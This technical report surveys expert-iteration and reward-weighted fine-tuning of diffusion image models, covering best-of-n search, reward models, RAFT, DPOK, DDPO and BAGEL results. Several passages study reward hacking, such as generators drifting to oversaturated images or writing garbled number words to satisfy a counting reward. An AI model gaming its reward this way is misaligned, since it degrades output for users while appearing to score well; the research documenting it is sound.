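# Expert-iteration fine-tuning of diffusion models on reward-selected images

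## How a diffusion model is trained on its own best images

Expert-iteration fine-tuning improves a text-to-image model by training it on images it generated. For each prompt in a large set, the developer generates several images and scores them with a reward model, which takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns a number for how good it is. The developer then trains the text-to-image model further on the high-scoring images. This cycle is called a round, and the improved model can generate the images for the next one. The method needs no new photographs, and no human judgement beyond what went into the reward model.

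The same prompt yields images of very uneven quality, depending on the random noise from which generation starts, and the method relies on this variation. Generating several images and keeping the best is effective, but every request then requires computation for images that are discarded. Training the model on the best images is an attempt to do this extra computation only once.

### From noise to image

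A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, a survey by Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), describes two processes. The forward process adds random noise to a training image step by step, and a neural network learns the reverse process of removing it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and runs only the reverse process, with the prompt as a further input to the network. Most current systems do this in a latent space, a compressed encoding of the image, because working directly on pixels takes far more computation.

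Flow-matching models, among them Stable Diffusion 3.5, set up the same task in a slightly different way. Write x for a clean image in latent form, ε for random noise, c for the prompt and t for the noise level, which runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The noised image is a mixture:

x_t = (1 − t)·x + t·ε

The network receives x_t, t and c, and predicts the direction that leads from the image to the noise, ε − x. Call its prediction v(x_t, t, c). Training minimises the squared error, averaged over random noise and random noise levels, with a weight w(t) that sets how much each level counts:

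L(x, c) = average of w(t)·‖(ε − x) − v(x_t, t, c)‖²

*Reflect-DiT* (Li, Kallidromitis et al., 2025) uses this form to fine-tune a model on images that passed a check. Older diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor SDXL predict the noise ε itself, and their loss, also a denoising loss, is the squared error of that prediction.

Generation runs the network from t = 1 down to 0. The simplest sampler moves from noise level t to a slightly lower level s by computing x_s = x_t + (s − t)·v. The same prediction also gives an estimate of the finished image, x_t − t·v, without running the network again. In *Keystone*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call the decoded estimate a preview, and found that early previews are blurry but often already show how many objects there will be and where. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise, or seed, determines every later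 step.

The denoising loss has the same form whether x is a photograph or an image the model generated, so fine-tuning on selected images is ordinary training on a different data set. The reward affects training only through the choice of images or, in reward-weighted training, through a factor that multiplies each image's loss. Training doesn't require differentiating the reward model, so the score can come from an object detector or from a language model that answers questions about the image.

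Many experiments freeze the original network and train a small addition to it called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. For a weight matrix W, the adapter consists of two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to W, giving W + BA. If B starts at zero, the adapted network initially behaves exactly like the original. The adapter has far fewer parameters than W, which saves memory during training.

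### What reward models measure and miss

Many reward models build on CLIP or BLIP, networks that relate images to text. The CLIP score is the similarity between CLIP's encodings of the image and the prompt. An aesthetic predictor is a small network that rates an image from its CLIP encoding, without using the prompt. HPS, PickScore and ImageReward are trained on human choices between images. VQAScore is the probability that a model that answers questions about pictures gives to "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes.

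Reward models trained on human choices usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that a person prefers image A to image B at σ(r(A) − r(B)). Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. Under this scheme, only differences between scores for the same prompt are meaningful, and selection uses those differences.

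Reward models can miss visible flaws in an image. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) assembled 202 pairs of images, each pair made for one prompt. One image in each pair was free of artifacts, and the other had flaws such as distorted objects, duplicated limbs or two things fused into one. They then measured how often a reward model gave the clean image the higher score, with 0.50 being chance. ImageReward reached 0.68, HPS 0.53 and the aesthetic predictor 0.42, so choosing by aesthetic score would have picked the flawed image more often than not. The set is small, and the team built it to test its own detector (which scored 0.80), so the exact order of the reward models deserves little weight.

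Hong and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train an image generator, Janus-Pro, on several rewards. Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colour, and the model's other metrics began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training on an object detector's score produced plain scenes with the object in the middle. Structural artifacts appeared under every reward they tried, and combining HPS with the detector helped only partly. Janus-Pro builds its images piece by piece rather than by denoising, so these results are evidence about the rewards more than about any particular method of training diffusion models. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that some reward models encourage unrequested, garbled text.

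A selected artifact is a flaw or habit that becomes more common because the reward model scores it highly. Over-optimisation is the broader failure in which the training reward keeps rising while independent measures of quality stall or fall. Much of the literature calls this reward hacking, which *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines as rising scores on images that people judge to be worse.

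### What search gains, and what it costs

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. It generates n images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) reports that spending extra computation on a search over starting noise improves results substantially beyond what more denoising steps achieve. It also finds that every scoring function has its own biases, and that no combination of scoring function and search method is best for all tasks.

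Guimarães and Perona (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*, measured the gain from generating four images instead of one and using ImageReward to choose among them. Two other measures were not used in the choice: GenEval, a benchmark of 553 prompts that uses a detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions, and a panel of human raters who judged whether each image matched its prompt. The times are for one search on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre processor.

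| Model | ImageReward, one image → best of 4 | GenEval | Share that raters accepted | Time for best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | −0.159 → 0.655 | 0.434 → 0.542 | 0.431 → 0.594 | 2.65 s |
| SDXL | 0.431 → 1.098 | 0.529 → 0.629 | 0.531 → 0.682 | 12.48 s |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1.045 → 1.336 | 0.713 → 0.747 | 0.787 → 0.831 | 35.97 s |

For SDXL, choosing among four images raised the share of images that people accepted from 53% to 68%. The strongest of the three models gained much less. Guimarães and Perona observe that once ImageReward is high, further increases improve GenEval scores only slightly.

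Generation time rises roughly in proportion to n. Best-of-8 on SDXL took 23.9 seconds, nearly twice as long as best-of-4. *ProxySearch* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that each extra candidate takes 28 to 50 denoising steps, the full run of a standard model. Large searches soon require too much compute to be a practical way of serving users. Li and colleagues used best-of-20 to raise the GenEval score of SANA-1.0, a compact generator, from 0.62 to 0.75. They also cite a result for its larger successor, SANA-1.5, in which best-of-2048 raised the score from 0.76 to 0.80, but they call 2,048 samples per prompt impractical.

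Best-of-n wastes effort because it finishes every image, including the hopeless ones. Particle search runs several partly denoised images in parallel, scores them along the way, copies the promising ones and drops the rest. In the version by Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, each unfinished image, or particle, receives a weight at each checkpoint, and the algorithm draws the next set of particles at random in proportion to those weights. The weights along a path must multiply out to exp(λ·r), where r is the reward of the finished image and λ sets the strength of the selection. Under that condition the procedure approximates sampling from a tilted distribution:

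p*(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(λ·r(x))

Here p is the original model's distribution, and ∝ means that the right-hand side must be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. High-reward images become more likely, but an image that the original model would never make stays impossible. In *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe the same distribution as the one that maximises average reward minus α times the KL divergence from the original model, where α = 1/λ. The KL divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved from the original, so a small α allows a large move.

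Particle search depends on scoring images before they are finished, and common reward models do this badly. Fan and colleagues tested ImageReward on pairs of images that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium generated from counting prompts, where one finished image was right and the other wrong. ImageReward ordered 72% of the pairs correctly from the finished images, but only 52%, close to chance, from previews at step 8 of 40. In their runs, the quality of the judge mattered more than the amount of search. A single sample took 40 network evaluations and scored 0.68 on GenEval. Best-of-4 with VQAScore took 160 evaluations and scored 0.76, while particle search with ImageReward used the same number and scored only 0.71. When they discarded weak candidates early by asking a better judge specific questions about the previews, they scored 0.82 with 144 evaluations.

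Searching harder for high-reward images can also make them worse by other measures. Guimarães and Perona compared a tree search called DSearch with best-of-4 on SDXL, using the same amount of computation for each. DSearch scored higher on ImageReward (1.186 against 1.098) but lower on GenEval (0.589 against 0.629), and raters accepted fewer of its images (65% against 68%). The same reversal occurred on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Over-optimisation can therefore begin before any training, and a model that imitates the output of such a search learns from images that are already over-optimised.

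### The loop and its origin

Each round of training samples several images per prompt from the current model, scores them, selects or weights them by reward, and fine-tunes the model on them with the denoising loss. The next round starts from the new model. RAFT, one of the first algorithms to do this with Stable Diffusion, follows these steps almost exactly. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) had earlier introduced the idea, called expert iteration, for the board game Hex. A slow tree search, the expert, finds better moves than a fast neural network, the apprentice. The network trains to imitate the search, and the improved network then guides the next search. In the first imitation stage, the network became about as strong as the search it copied, winning 87 of 162 games against it, and a search that used this network beat the plain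 search in 97% of games. AlphaZero trains its network on its own tree search in the same way (*Policy Gradient Search*, 2019). Unlike the quality of an image, the winner of a Hex game is determined by the rules.

Researchers also applied the loop to language models, as self-training. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) used it for machine translation in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*. Their "Grow" step samples many translations from the current model, and their "Improve" steps fine-tune it on those above a reward threshold that rises each time. They kept the original training data in the mixture so that the model would not drift too far, an early use of what this report calls reference data. A second Grow step added 5.3 points of reward (on a scale of 100) on one data set and 0.8 on another. Their best model needed fewer than 10 samples per sentence to match the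 original model's best-of-200 result. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) describes a simplified version as expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between weighting the samples by how likely they are to earn a high reward and fitting the model to the weighted samples.

### Measuring what the model keeps

Anthony and colleagues name two factors that control how fast expert iteration learns: the gap in performance between the apprentice and the improved expert, and how close the new apprentice comes to the expert it learns from. Both have direct counterparts for images. The search gain is the mean reward of searched images minus the mean reward of single samples from the same model on the same prompts. Retention is the share of that gain which the fine-tuned model shows in single samples, with no search at generation time:

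retention = (trained model's mean reward − base mean) / (searched mean reward − base mean)

If the rewards of a model's images for a given prompt are normally distributed, the best of four images scores on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. A model fine-tuned on these winners would keep all of that gain if it reproduced their distribution exactly. If its single samples average 0.6 standard deviations above the old mean, it has kept 58% of the gain (0.6/1.03).

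The figure means little without n. The expected gain is 0.56 standard deviations for best-of-2, 1.42 for best-of-8 and 1.77 for best-of-16, so an improvement of 0.6 standard deviations is 106%, 42% or 34% of the gain from search, depending on n. The calculation also helps explain why strong models gain less, since selection can only exploit differences in reward between samples. If rewards were normal, the ImageReward gains in the table above would imply a typical spread between images for one prompt of about 0.65 on SDXL and 0.28 on Stable Diffusion 3.5, the stronger model.

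Retention can differ widely between training prompts, new prompts and an independent measure. A model can score well on its training prompts by memorising the selected pictures. New prompts test whether it has learned anything general, and some of what search finds may not generalise. For example, a model learns little about counting from a lucky seed that puts the right number of objects on a table. Uehara and colleagues point to a further loss that affects every prompt, because information can disappear when fine-tuning converts reward feedback into data the model can use.

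An independent measure also differs because the reward contains error. If the reward is the sum of true quality and an unrelated error, both normally distributed, choosing the image with the highest reward raises each part in proportion to its variance. An error that makes up a third of the variance within a prompt therefore makes up a third of the search gain. Training may also preserve the two parts unequally. An error that favours brighter colour, for example, applies to every prompt and is probably easier to learn than correct counting. The model would then keep more of the error than of the quality.

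*Noise Hypernetworks* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to adjust the starting noise of a frozen generator, using a mixture of four reward models, and tests it on GenEval, an independent measure whose prompts were absent from training. SD-Turbo, a one-step generator, scored 0.49 alone, 0.57 with the trained network and 0.60 with best-of-n, so the network retained 73% of the gain from best-of-n. For SANA-Sprint the scores were 0.70, 0.75 and 0.79, a retention of 56%. These ratios are imprecise because the scores are rounded to two decimals; the first could be anything from 64% to 82%. Generation with the network took 0.3 seconds per image, compared with 10 and 15 seconds for the searches. The method follows the gradient of the reward and does not train on selected images, so the figures show only what is attainable. Fine-tuning SANA-Sprint directly with a LoRA adapter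 on the same rewards lowered its GenEval score from 0.70 to 0.67, so retention on this measure was negative.

In any experiment with the loop, how much of the gain from search remains when the trained model generates only one image per prompt, on which prompts and by which measure? When do further rounds stop helping? Do flaws that raise the reward score build up from round to round?

Saturation, the point at which more rounds add nothing, should depend partly on how much search can still improve the model's images after training. Guimarães and Perona ran best-of-4 on a version of SDXL already trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that uses pairs of images ranked by people. Search raised its ImageReward from 0.894 to 1.300, a gain of 0.41, compared with 0.67 for the original SDXL, so another round of training would have had a smaller improvement to learn from.

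In the worst case, flaws that the reward model scores highly accumulate quickly. If a flaw appears in 5% of images and always wins the comparison, best-of-4 selects it whenever at least one of the four candidates has it, which happens for 19% of prompts. If the model then copied its winners perfectly, a second round would raise the share to 56%. In practice, flaws accumulate more slowly because reward models are less consistent, training copies the winners less faithfully, and reference data pulls the model back towards where it started.

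## Weighting images by reward: Stable Diffusion in 2023 and BAGEL in 2026

Reward-weighted training keeps every sampled image and multiplies its denoising loss by a number that rises with its reward, so high-scoring images influence the network more. *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tried this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a single round of sampling and training. Later experiments adapted its loss or used it as a baseline.

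### The 2023 experiment

Stable Diffusion 1.5 often drew the wrong number of objects and sometimes the wrong colours or backgrounds, so Lee and colleagues wrote about 2,700 prompts, such as "Two blue dogs in the forest", to test these. They generated 27,528 images, and human labellers marked each one good or bad depending on whether it matched its prompt. The labellers accepted 70% of the images for colour prompts but only 34% for counting prompts. The researchers then trained a small network to predict these labels from CLIP's encodings of the image and the prompt, and used its output, between 0 and 1, as the reward r.

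The fine-tuning loss has two terms:

L(θ) = average over generated images of [−r(x, c)·log p_θ(x|c)] + β · average over real images of [−log p_θ(x|c)]

θ is the network's parameters, and p_θ(x|c) is the probability that the model generates image x from prompt c. The first term makes generated images more probable in proportion to their reward. The second term, weighted by β, is ordinary training on reference data, here 625,000 captioned images from the web collection LAION-5B. Each of the 10,000 updates used 256 generated images and 256 real ones.

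Nine raters then compared four images from the fine-tuned model with four from the original on each of 120 prompts, half of which named objects absent from the labelled set. On half of all the prompts, at least seven raters judged that the fine-tuned model's images matched the prompt better. Image quality fell slightly, with at least seven raters preferring the quality of the original model's images on 15% of prompts and the fine-tuned model's on 10%.

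For some prompts the fine-tuned model produced oversaturated images that no longer looked like photographs, and it occasionally duplicated objects. Lee and colleagues suspect that similar images had scored highly in the training set, in which case selecting by reward would have favoured the saturation. They had asked the labellers mainly whether each image matched its prompt, so an oversaturated picture of three dogs could still be rated good if the prompt asked for three dogs.

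They also varied the training data and measured FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better).

| Training data | Mean reward, 120 test prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.43 | 13.97 |
| Labelled images | 0.69 | 26.59 |
| Labelled images and 16,000 unlabelled ones | 0.79 | 21.02 |
| The same, with real images | 0.79 | 16.76 |

Adding the real images removed about 60% of the remaining rise in FID without lowering the reward. Much of the damage to image quality in this experiment was therefore not needed to reach the higher reward.

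### What the weighted loss optimises

Multiplying an image's loss by a weight has the same effect, on average, as showing the network that image more often. Let p be the distribution the images came from, w(x) the weight of image x (never negative), and Z the average weight. Then

average over p of w(x)·L(x) = Z · average over q of L(x), where q(x) = p(x)·w(x)/Z

Z does not depend on the network, so minimising the weighted loss is equivalent to ordinary training on the reweighted distribution q. *Fenchel Tilting* (2026) derives this for both noise-predicting and flow-matching models. It also shows that the network's ideal output for a noised image y is E[w·A | y] / E[w | y], where A is the training target (the noise, for example). This is the weighted average of the targets over all the clean images that could have produced y. *Energy-Weighted Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*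 (2025) gives a similar weighted loss for learning an exponentially tilted distribution directly, and *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* (2025) uses the same identity to reweight in every round.

Lee and colleagues wrote their loss with log p_θ(x|c), which a diffusion model cannot easily compute because doing so requires summing the probabilities of every denoising path that ends in x. The denoising loss replaces it. With suitable weights on the noise levels, this loss is an upper bound on −log p_θ(x|c), up to a constant. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) prove in *DPOK* that a similar bound holds when both the loss and the negative log-likelihood are weighted by reward, provided every weight is positive. However, lowering a bound need not lower the quantity it bounds by the same amount. For this reason, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023),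 in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, call reward weighting of diffusion models "not theoretically justified" and only a very approximate way to maximise reward.

By the identity above, a network that could fit its data perfectly would reach q under either loss, so that objection applies only to imperfect fits. The approximation matters because real networks fit imperfectly, and the errors that raise the denoising loss most may not be the ones that lower the likelihood most.

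The choice of weight decides what q looks like. Suppose that three images for one prompt have rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. They would divide the total weight as follows:

| Weight | Reward 0.2 | Reward 0.5 | Reward 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 12.5% | 31.3% | 56.3% |
| r + 1 | 26.1% | 32.6% | 41.3% |
| exp(5r) | 2.6% | 11.6% | 85.8% |
| 1 if r ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Lee and colleagues weighted each image linearly, by its reward r, so the weights depend on where the reward scale has its zero. Adding a positive constant to every reward makes the weights relatively more equal, even though the ranking and the differences between images stay the same. Their reward ran from 0 to 1, so they could use it directly. ImageReward often gives negative scores, and a negative weight would train the network to increase its loss on that image. Fan, Watkins and colleagues therefore added a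 constant to ImageReward and set any weight that was still negative to zero; without this step, training sometimes failed. *Diffusion Controller* (2026) describes linear weighting as heuristic.

Exponential weights avoid the problem, since adding a constant to all rewards multiplies every weight by the same factor. They also aim training at the tilted distribution, the same target as particle search. A short derivation shows why this distribution strikes the best balance between average reward and KL divergence from the original model, p₀. The objective is

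J(p) = average over p of r(x) − α·KL(p‖p₀)

Write the tilted distribution as p*(x) = p₀(x)·exp(r(x)/α)/Z, where Z now makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(x) = α·log(p*(x)/p₀(x)) + α·log Z. Substituting this for r in the objective leaves

J(p) = α·log Z − α·KL(p‖p*)

A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so p* is the unique maximizer. *Timestep Weighting* (2026) states the same result and adds the condition that Z is finite. To train towards p*, a developer can sample images from p₀ and weight each one by exp(r/α), which rises more steeply with reward when α is small.

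However, maximising weighted likelihood minimises KL(p*‖p_θ), whereas the objective J penalises the reverse divergence, KL(p_θ‖p*). The first is large when the model leaves out images that p* contains, and the second is large when the model generates images that are rare under p*. An imperfect network trained with weights will therefore tend to cover all the good images but also generate some mediocre ones, which is one reason to expect retention below 100%.

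### Reward weighting against online reinforcement learning

Black and colleagues compared weighting with DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning method that treats each denoising step as a decision. The sampler adds Gaussian noise of known size at each step, so the probability of a step has an exact formula. DDPO raises the probability of steps that led to high-reward images. The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and three rewards, which favoured small JPEG files, large JPEG files, and high scores from an aesthetic predictor. One version of weighting used exponential weights, while the other discarded the lowest-scoring 90% of each prompt's images and weighted the rest equally.

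DDPO reached higher rewards than either version of weighting on all three tasks with the same number of reward evaluations. The two versions performed about equally well, so Black and colleagues preferred the filter, which is simpler and needs less computation.

DDPO also trained on fresher data. It generated 256 images at a time, while weighting generated 10,000 per round and made 400 updates on them. To separate the two effects, Black and colleagues split weighting's samples into more, smaller rounds. This improved results up to a point and then made them worse, and no setting matched DDPO's final reward. Overfitting may explain the decline, because each round kept the same number of updates and smaller rounds therefore meant more training on fewer images.

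A higher reward did not always mean a better image. When Black and colleagues trained with DDPO for long enough on a reward for large image files, the images became noise. In another test, the reward depended on whether a vision-language model judged that pictures showed the right number of animals. DDPO learned to write garbled number words on the pictures instead of drawing the right number of animals.

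Fan, Watkins and colleagues also used reinforcement learning in their method, DPOK, with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. They compared DPOK with reward-weighted training by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA adapters, using ImageReward as the reward model. Each test used a single prompt, such as "Four wolves in the park", and each method trained on 20,000 images. Reward-weighted training used a fixed set of images generated by the original model, while DPOK generated new images as it trained.

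Both methods raised ImageReward, and DPOK raised it further on all four prompts. The weighted model often produced oversaturated images, as in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, and on some prompts its aesthetic score fell below the original model's. Eight raters preferred DPOK's images for quality and for their match to the prompt. Each model trained on only one prompt, so the comparison provides little evidence about training on a varied set of prompts. The two methods also use different objectives, so the comparison does not isolate the value of fresh images.

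Fan, Watkins and colleagues tried two ways to keep the weighted model closer to the original. Adding a larger constant to the rewards, which evens out the weights, barely improved the images and tended to lower ImageReward. Penalising the distance between the two models' predictions reduced the oversaturation more effectively, but a strong penalty lowered ImageReward considerably. They found no setting that gave the weighted model both a high reward and a high aesthetic score. Lee and colleagues had got better results using real images as reference data, although with different prompts and a different reward.

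Reward weighting also performed poorly in two other comparisons. *ImageReward* (2023), which introduced the reward model of that name, reports that reward-weighted training did not beat the baseline and attributes this to the influence of poor images that still carried weight. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that people preferred its reinforcement-learning model to a reward-weighted one. Each paper was promoting a competing method, and neither was designed to find the best weights.

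### BAGEL: weighting against filtering

Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training*, returned to reward weighting because online reinforcement learning required too much compute for their model, BAGEL. The model has 14 billion parameters and can reason in text about a prompt before generating the image by flow matching. Each denoising step requires a full pass through the network.

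They chose prompts on which BAGEL succeeds only some of the time, covering relative positions, unusual orientations, written text, counting, and altered objects such as a mug without a handle. They generated 100 passages of reasoning with images for each of roughly 3,500 prompts, or 357,300 samples in total. The reward was a version of VQAScore based on the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. Its scores clustered near 0 and near 1, while those of ImageReward and four other candidates had a single narrow peak.

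Chen and colleagues trained for one round with the weight exp(5r), which they applied to the loss on the reasoning text, the loss on the image, or both. For comparison, they trained one model on all the samples without weights and another on only the samples that scored at least 0.5. This filter kept 204,181 samples, or 57.1%.

The benchmarks other than GenEval are DPG-Bench, which uses long, detailed prompts; WISE, which requires general knowledge; and OneIG-Bench, which includes separate scores for written text and diversity. Higher scores are better on all the benchmarks.

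| Training | GenEval | DPG-Bench | WISE | OneIG text | OneIG diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original BAGEL, with reasoning) | 0.78 | 84.01 | 0.70 | 0.020 | 0.209 |
| All samples, unweighted | 0.79 | 83.57 | 0.68 | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| Filter at 0.5 | 0.78 | 83.82 | 0.70 | 0.009 | 0.134 |
| Weighted text loss | 0.79 | 83.84 | 0.69 | 0.057 | 0.149 |
| Weighted image loss | 0.80 | 83.60 | 0.70 | 0.077 | 0.144 |
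| Both losses weighted | 0.83 | 84.37 | 0.72 | 0.189 | 0.141 |

Weighting both losses beat filtering on every benchmark and on all the OneIG-Bench scores, including three not shown in the table. The largest gain was in text rendering, though the score of 0.189 is still below the original BAGEL's 0.244 without reasoning. The choice of prompts mattered as much as the weights for this score. The same method scored 0.008 when Chen and colleagues took their prompts from a stock-photo collection.

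Stable Diffusion has no text loss, so the BAGEL run closest to weighting Stable Diffusion is the one that weighted only the image loss. That run beat the filter on GenEval and written text, tied on WISE, and lost on DPG-Bench. The choice of reward model also mattered. When Chen and colleagues weighted both losses by ImageReward instead, BAGEL scored 83.18 on DPG-Bench and 0.68 on WISE, below the filter on both.

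Diversity fell from 0.209 to 0.143 when BAGEL trained on all of its own samples without reward weights, and weighting both losses lowered it only slightly more. Nearly all of the drop therefore came from training on generated images with no real images mixed in, rather than from the reward weighting.

Chen and colleagues infer from the comparison that the gains come from how training applies the reward and not from filtering. But their filter was lenient. It kept an average of 57 of the 100 images for each prompt and gave an image that scored 0.5 the same influence as one that scored 1.0. Under exp(5r), the higher-scoring image has 12 times the weight of the other if r stays on its original scale. The weighted run therefore selected much more strongly than the filtered run, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the selection method from the effect of its strength.

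If rewards were normally distributed, the top 57.1% of images, which BAGEL's filter kept, would average about 0.69 standard deviations above the mean, not much more than best-of-2. The top 10%, which Black and colleagues kept, would average about 1.75. In their experiments, the stricter filter did about as well as exponential weights. BAGEL's filter also applied one threshold to all prompts, so it kept most images for easy prompts and few for hard ones. It kept every image for 4.7% of the prompts.

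The lenient threshold may not fully explain why the filtered model scored no better on GenEval than the model trained on everything. Because the scores cluster near 0 and 1, a threshold of 0.5 removes most outright failures. A model that copied the remaining samples perfectly would pass the threshold every time on the training prompts, compared with 57% before. Either BAGEL learned little from the removal of its failures, or what it learned did not carry over to GenEval's prompts. To separate these explanations, Chen and colleagues would need to train on the best few images for each prompt and measure the reward again. The result is evidence against a single loose threshold, but it provides little evidence about best-of-n selection.

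### What one round can show about retention

Lee and colleagues came close to measuring how much of the gain from search the fine-tuned model kept. For the search, they generated 16 images per prompt with the original model and kept the four with the highest reward. Raters then compared these with four unselected images from the fine-tuned model. On how well the images matched the prompt, the fine-tuned model won by at least seven votes to two on 20% of prompts and lost by that margin on 10%, which suggests that it kept the whole gain and perhaps more. On image quality, it won on 3% of prompts and lost on 20%, whereas search alone had not reduced quality.

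The gain in prompt match and the loss in image quality were both clearest on counting prompts. For objects absent from the labelled images, raters preferred the fine-tuned model's images for prompt match in 53% of comparisons and the searched images in 27%. For quality, they preferred the searched images in 52%. A retention figure based only on the reward would not have shown the loss in quality, because the reward model was trained only on whether an image matched its prompt.

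Chen and colleagues report that BAGEL's GenEval score rose from 0.78 to 0.83, but they give no search baseline, so their results don't show how much of the gain from search the trained model retains. Their data set has 100 scored images per prompt, which is enough to estimate the best-of-n result for any n up to 100. The missing data are scores for single images generated by the trained model on the same prompts. Using new prompts would also require a new search with the original model.

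A fixed data set also limits what the model can learn. If every image for a prompt fails, weighting can only favour the better failures, and any real improvement must come from other prompts. In Black and colleagues' experiments, for example, the original model never drew "a dolphin riding a bike" correctly. DDPO improved on prompts of this kind, and they attribute the improvement to training on related prompts at the same time.

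One round cannot show when further rounds would stop helping, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether BAGEL's gains would compound. A single round can also miss faults in the training procedure. Black and colleagues found one in classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that runs the network with and without the prompt at each step and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. They first trained only the prediction made with the prompt. The first round went normally, but performance then deteriorated rapidly. They think each update left the guidance strength slightly wrong, which degraded the images used to train the next round. Training the combined prediction solved the problem and did not change the result of the first round.

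## RAFT on Stable Diffusion: repeated training on the best of K

RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) trains a model only on the highest-scoring sample for each prompt, then repeats the process with the fine-tuned model. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) proposed it mainly as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning in language models, but also tried it on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The image experiments are small, and the paper's measurements of retention and over-optimisation come from its text experiments.

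### The algorithm

Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a batch of b prompts and generate K samples for each from the current model.
2. Score the samples and keep the highest-scoring one for each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the current model on the b winners.

The next round draws new prompts and samples from the new model, and this repeats until the reward stops rising. Step 2 is best-of-n with n = K. With Stable Diffusion, step 3 uses the ordinary denoising loss and weights every selected image equally. If b is 100 and K is 8, the model generates 800 images and trains on 100 of them.

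Dong and colleagues list four main settings: the batch size, the share of samples kept (1/K), the sampling temperature (which controls how varied a language model's outputs are), and an optional regulariser that discourages overfitting to the reward. The learning rate also matters. In a test on film reviews, a small learning rate raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts real text, by less than a larger one did. With the larger rate, RAFT lost more fluency than PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, at the same reward.

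The first version of the paper ranked the whole batch together, with one sample per prompt. This uses samples more efficiently, but it works only if scores for different prompts are comparable. Scores from reward models trained on human choices usually aren't, so the final version ranks samples within each prompt. Similarly, if an aesthetic predictor scored cat pictures higher than truck pictures, ranking them together would fill the training set with cat pictures.

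RAFT computes gradients only for the winners, which Dong and colleagues count as an advantage because a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass. The advantage is smaller for diffusion models, where generation takes most of the compute. With K = 8 and 50 denoising steps, finding one winner takes 400 network evaluations, while one training update on it takes about as much compute as three evaluations.

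### Ranks instead of reward values

Picking the top sample uses only the order of the scores, so adding a constant to them, doubling them or applying any other increasing function doesn't change which sample is picked. Linear reward weights depend on where the reward scale has its zero, and exponential weights depend on its units. PPO is sensitive to both, so Dong and colleagues subtracted 4.82 from the scores of one reward model and 14.4 from those of another so that rewards would start near zero, an adjustment RAFT doesn't need.

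The margin of a win has no influence either, so an image that narrowly beats seven others counts as much as one that is far better than the rest. If all the candidates fail, the least bad one still enters the training set. If 5% of a model's images for a prompt are correct, a set of eight candidates contains a correct one 34% of the time, and a set of 32 does so 81% of the time. Dong and colleagues warn that RAFT can get stuck when good samples are too rare, and suggest a first stage of training on expert examples. However, every prompt contributes one winner, so easy prompts cannot dominate the training set as they could under BAGEL's fixed threshold.

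In *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025) later grouped RAFT and its variants under the name GRAFT and showed that such methods can implicitly maximise a reshaped reward with a KL penalty.

Dong and colleagues also tested RAFT and PPO with a noisy reward, using language models and K = 32. In one run they added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score. In two others they gave the noise a random bias, which in one case was the same for all responses to a prompt. RAFT remained stable, while PPO learned much more slowly and ended with a lower true reward.

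Selection by rank tolerates this kind of error well. If the true rewards for a prompt have a standard deviation of 1.25, selecting by a score whose noise has a standard deviation of 1 still achieves 78% of the possible gain, because 1.25/√(1.25² + 1²) = 0.78. A bias shared by every response to a prompt doesn't change the ranking. But a model can't learn random noise the way it can learn a consistent preference for saturated colours, so the noise test provides no evidence about artifacts that selection favours.

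### Limiting drift and separating the steps

To keep the model close to where it started, a developer can rank samples by an adjusted reward:

r̂(x, c) = r(x, c) − β·[log p_t(x|c) − log p₀(x|c)]

Here p_t is the current model, p₀ is the original one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The bracketed term is large for samples that training has made much more likely. Its average over the current model's samples is the KL divergence from the original model.

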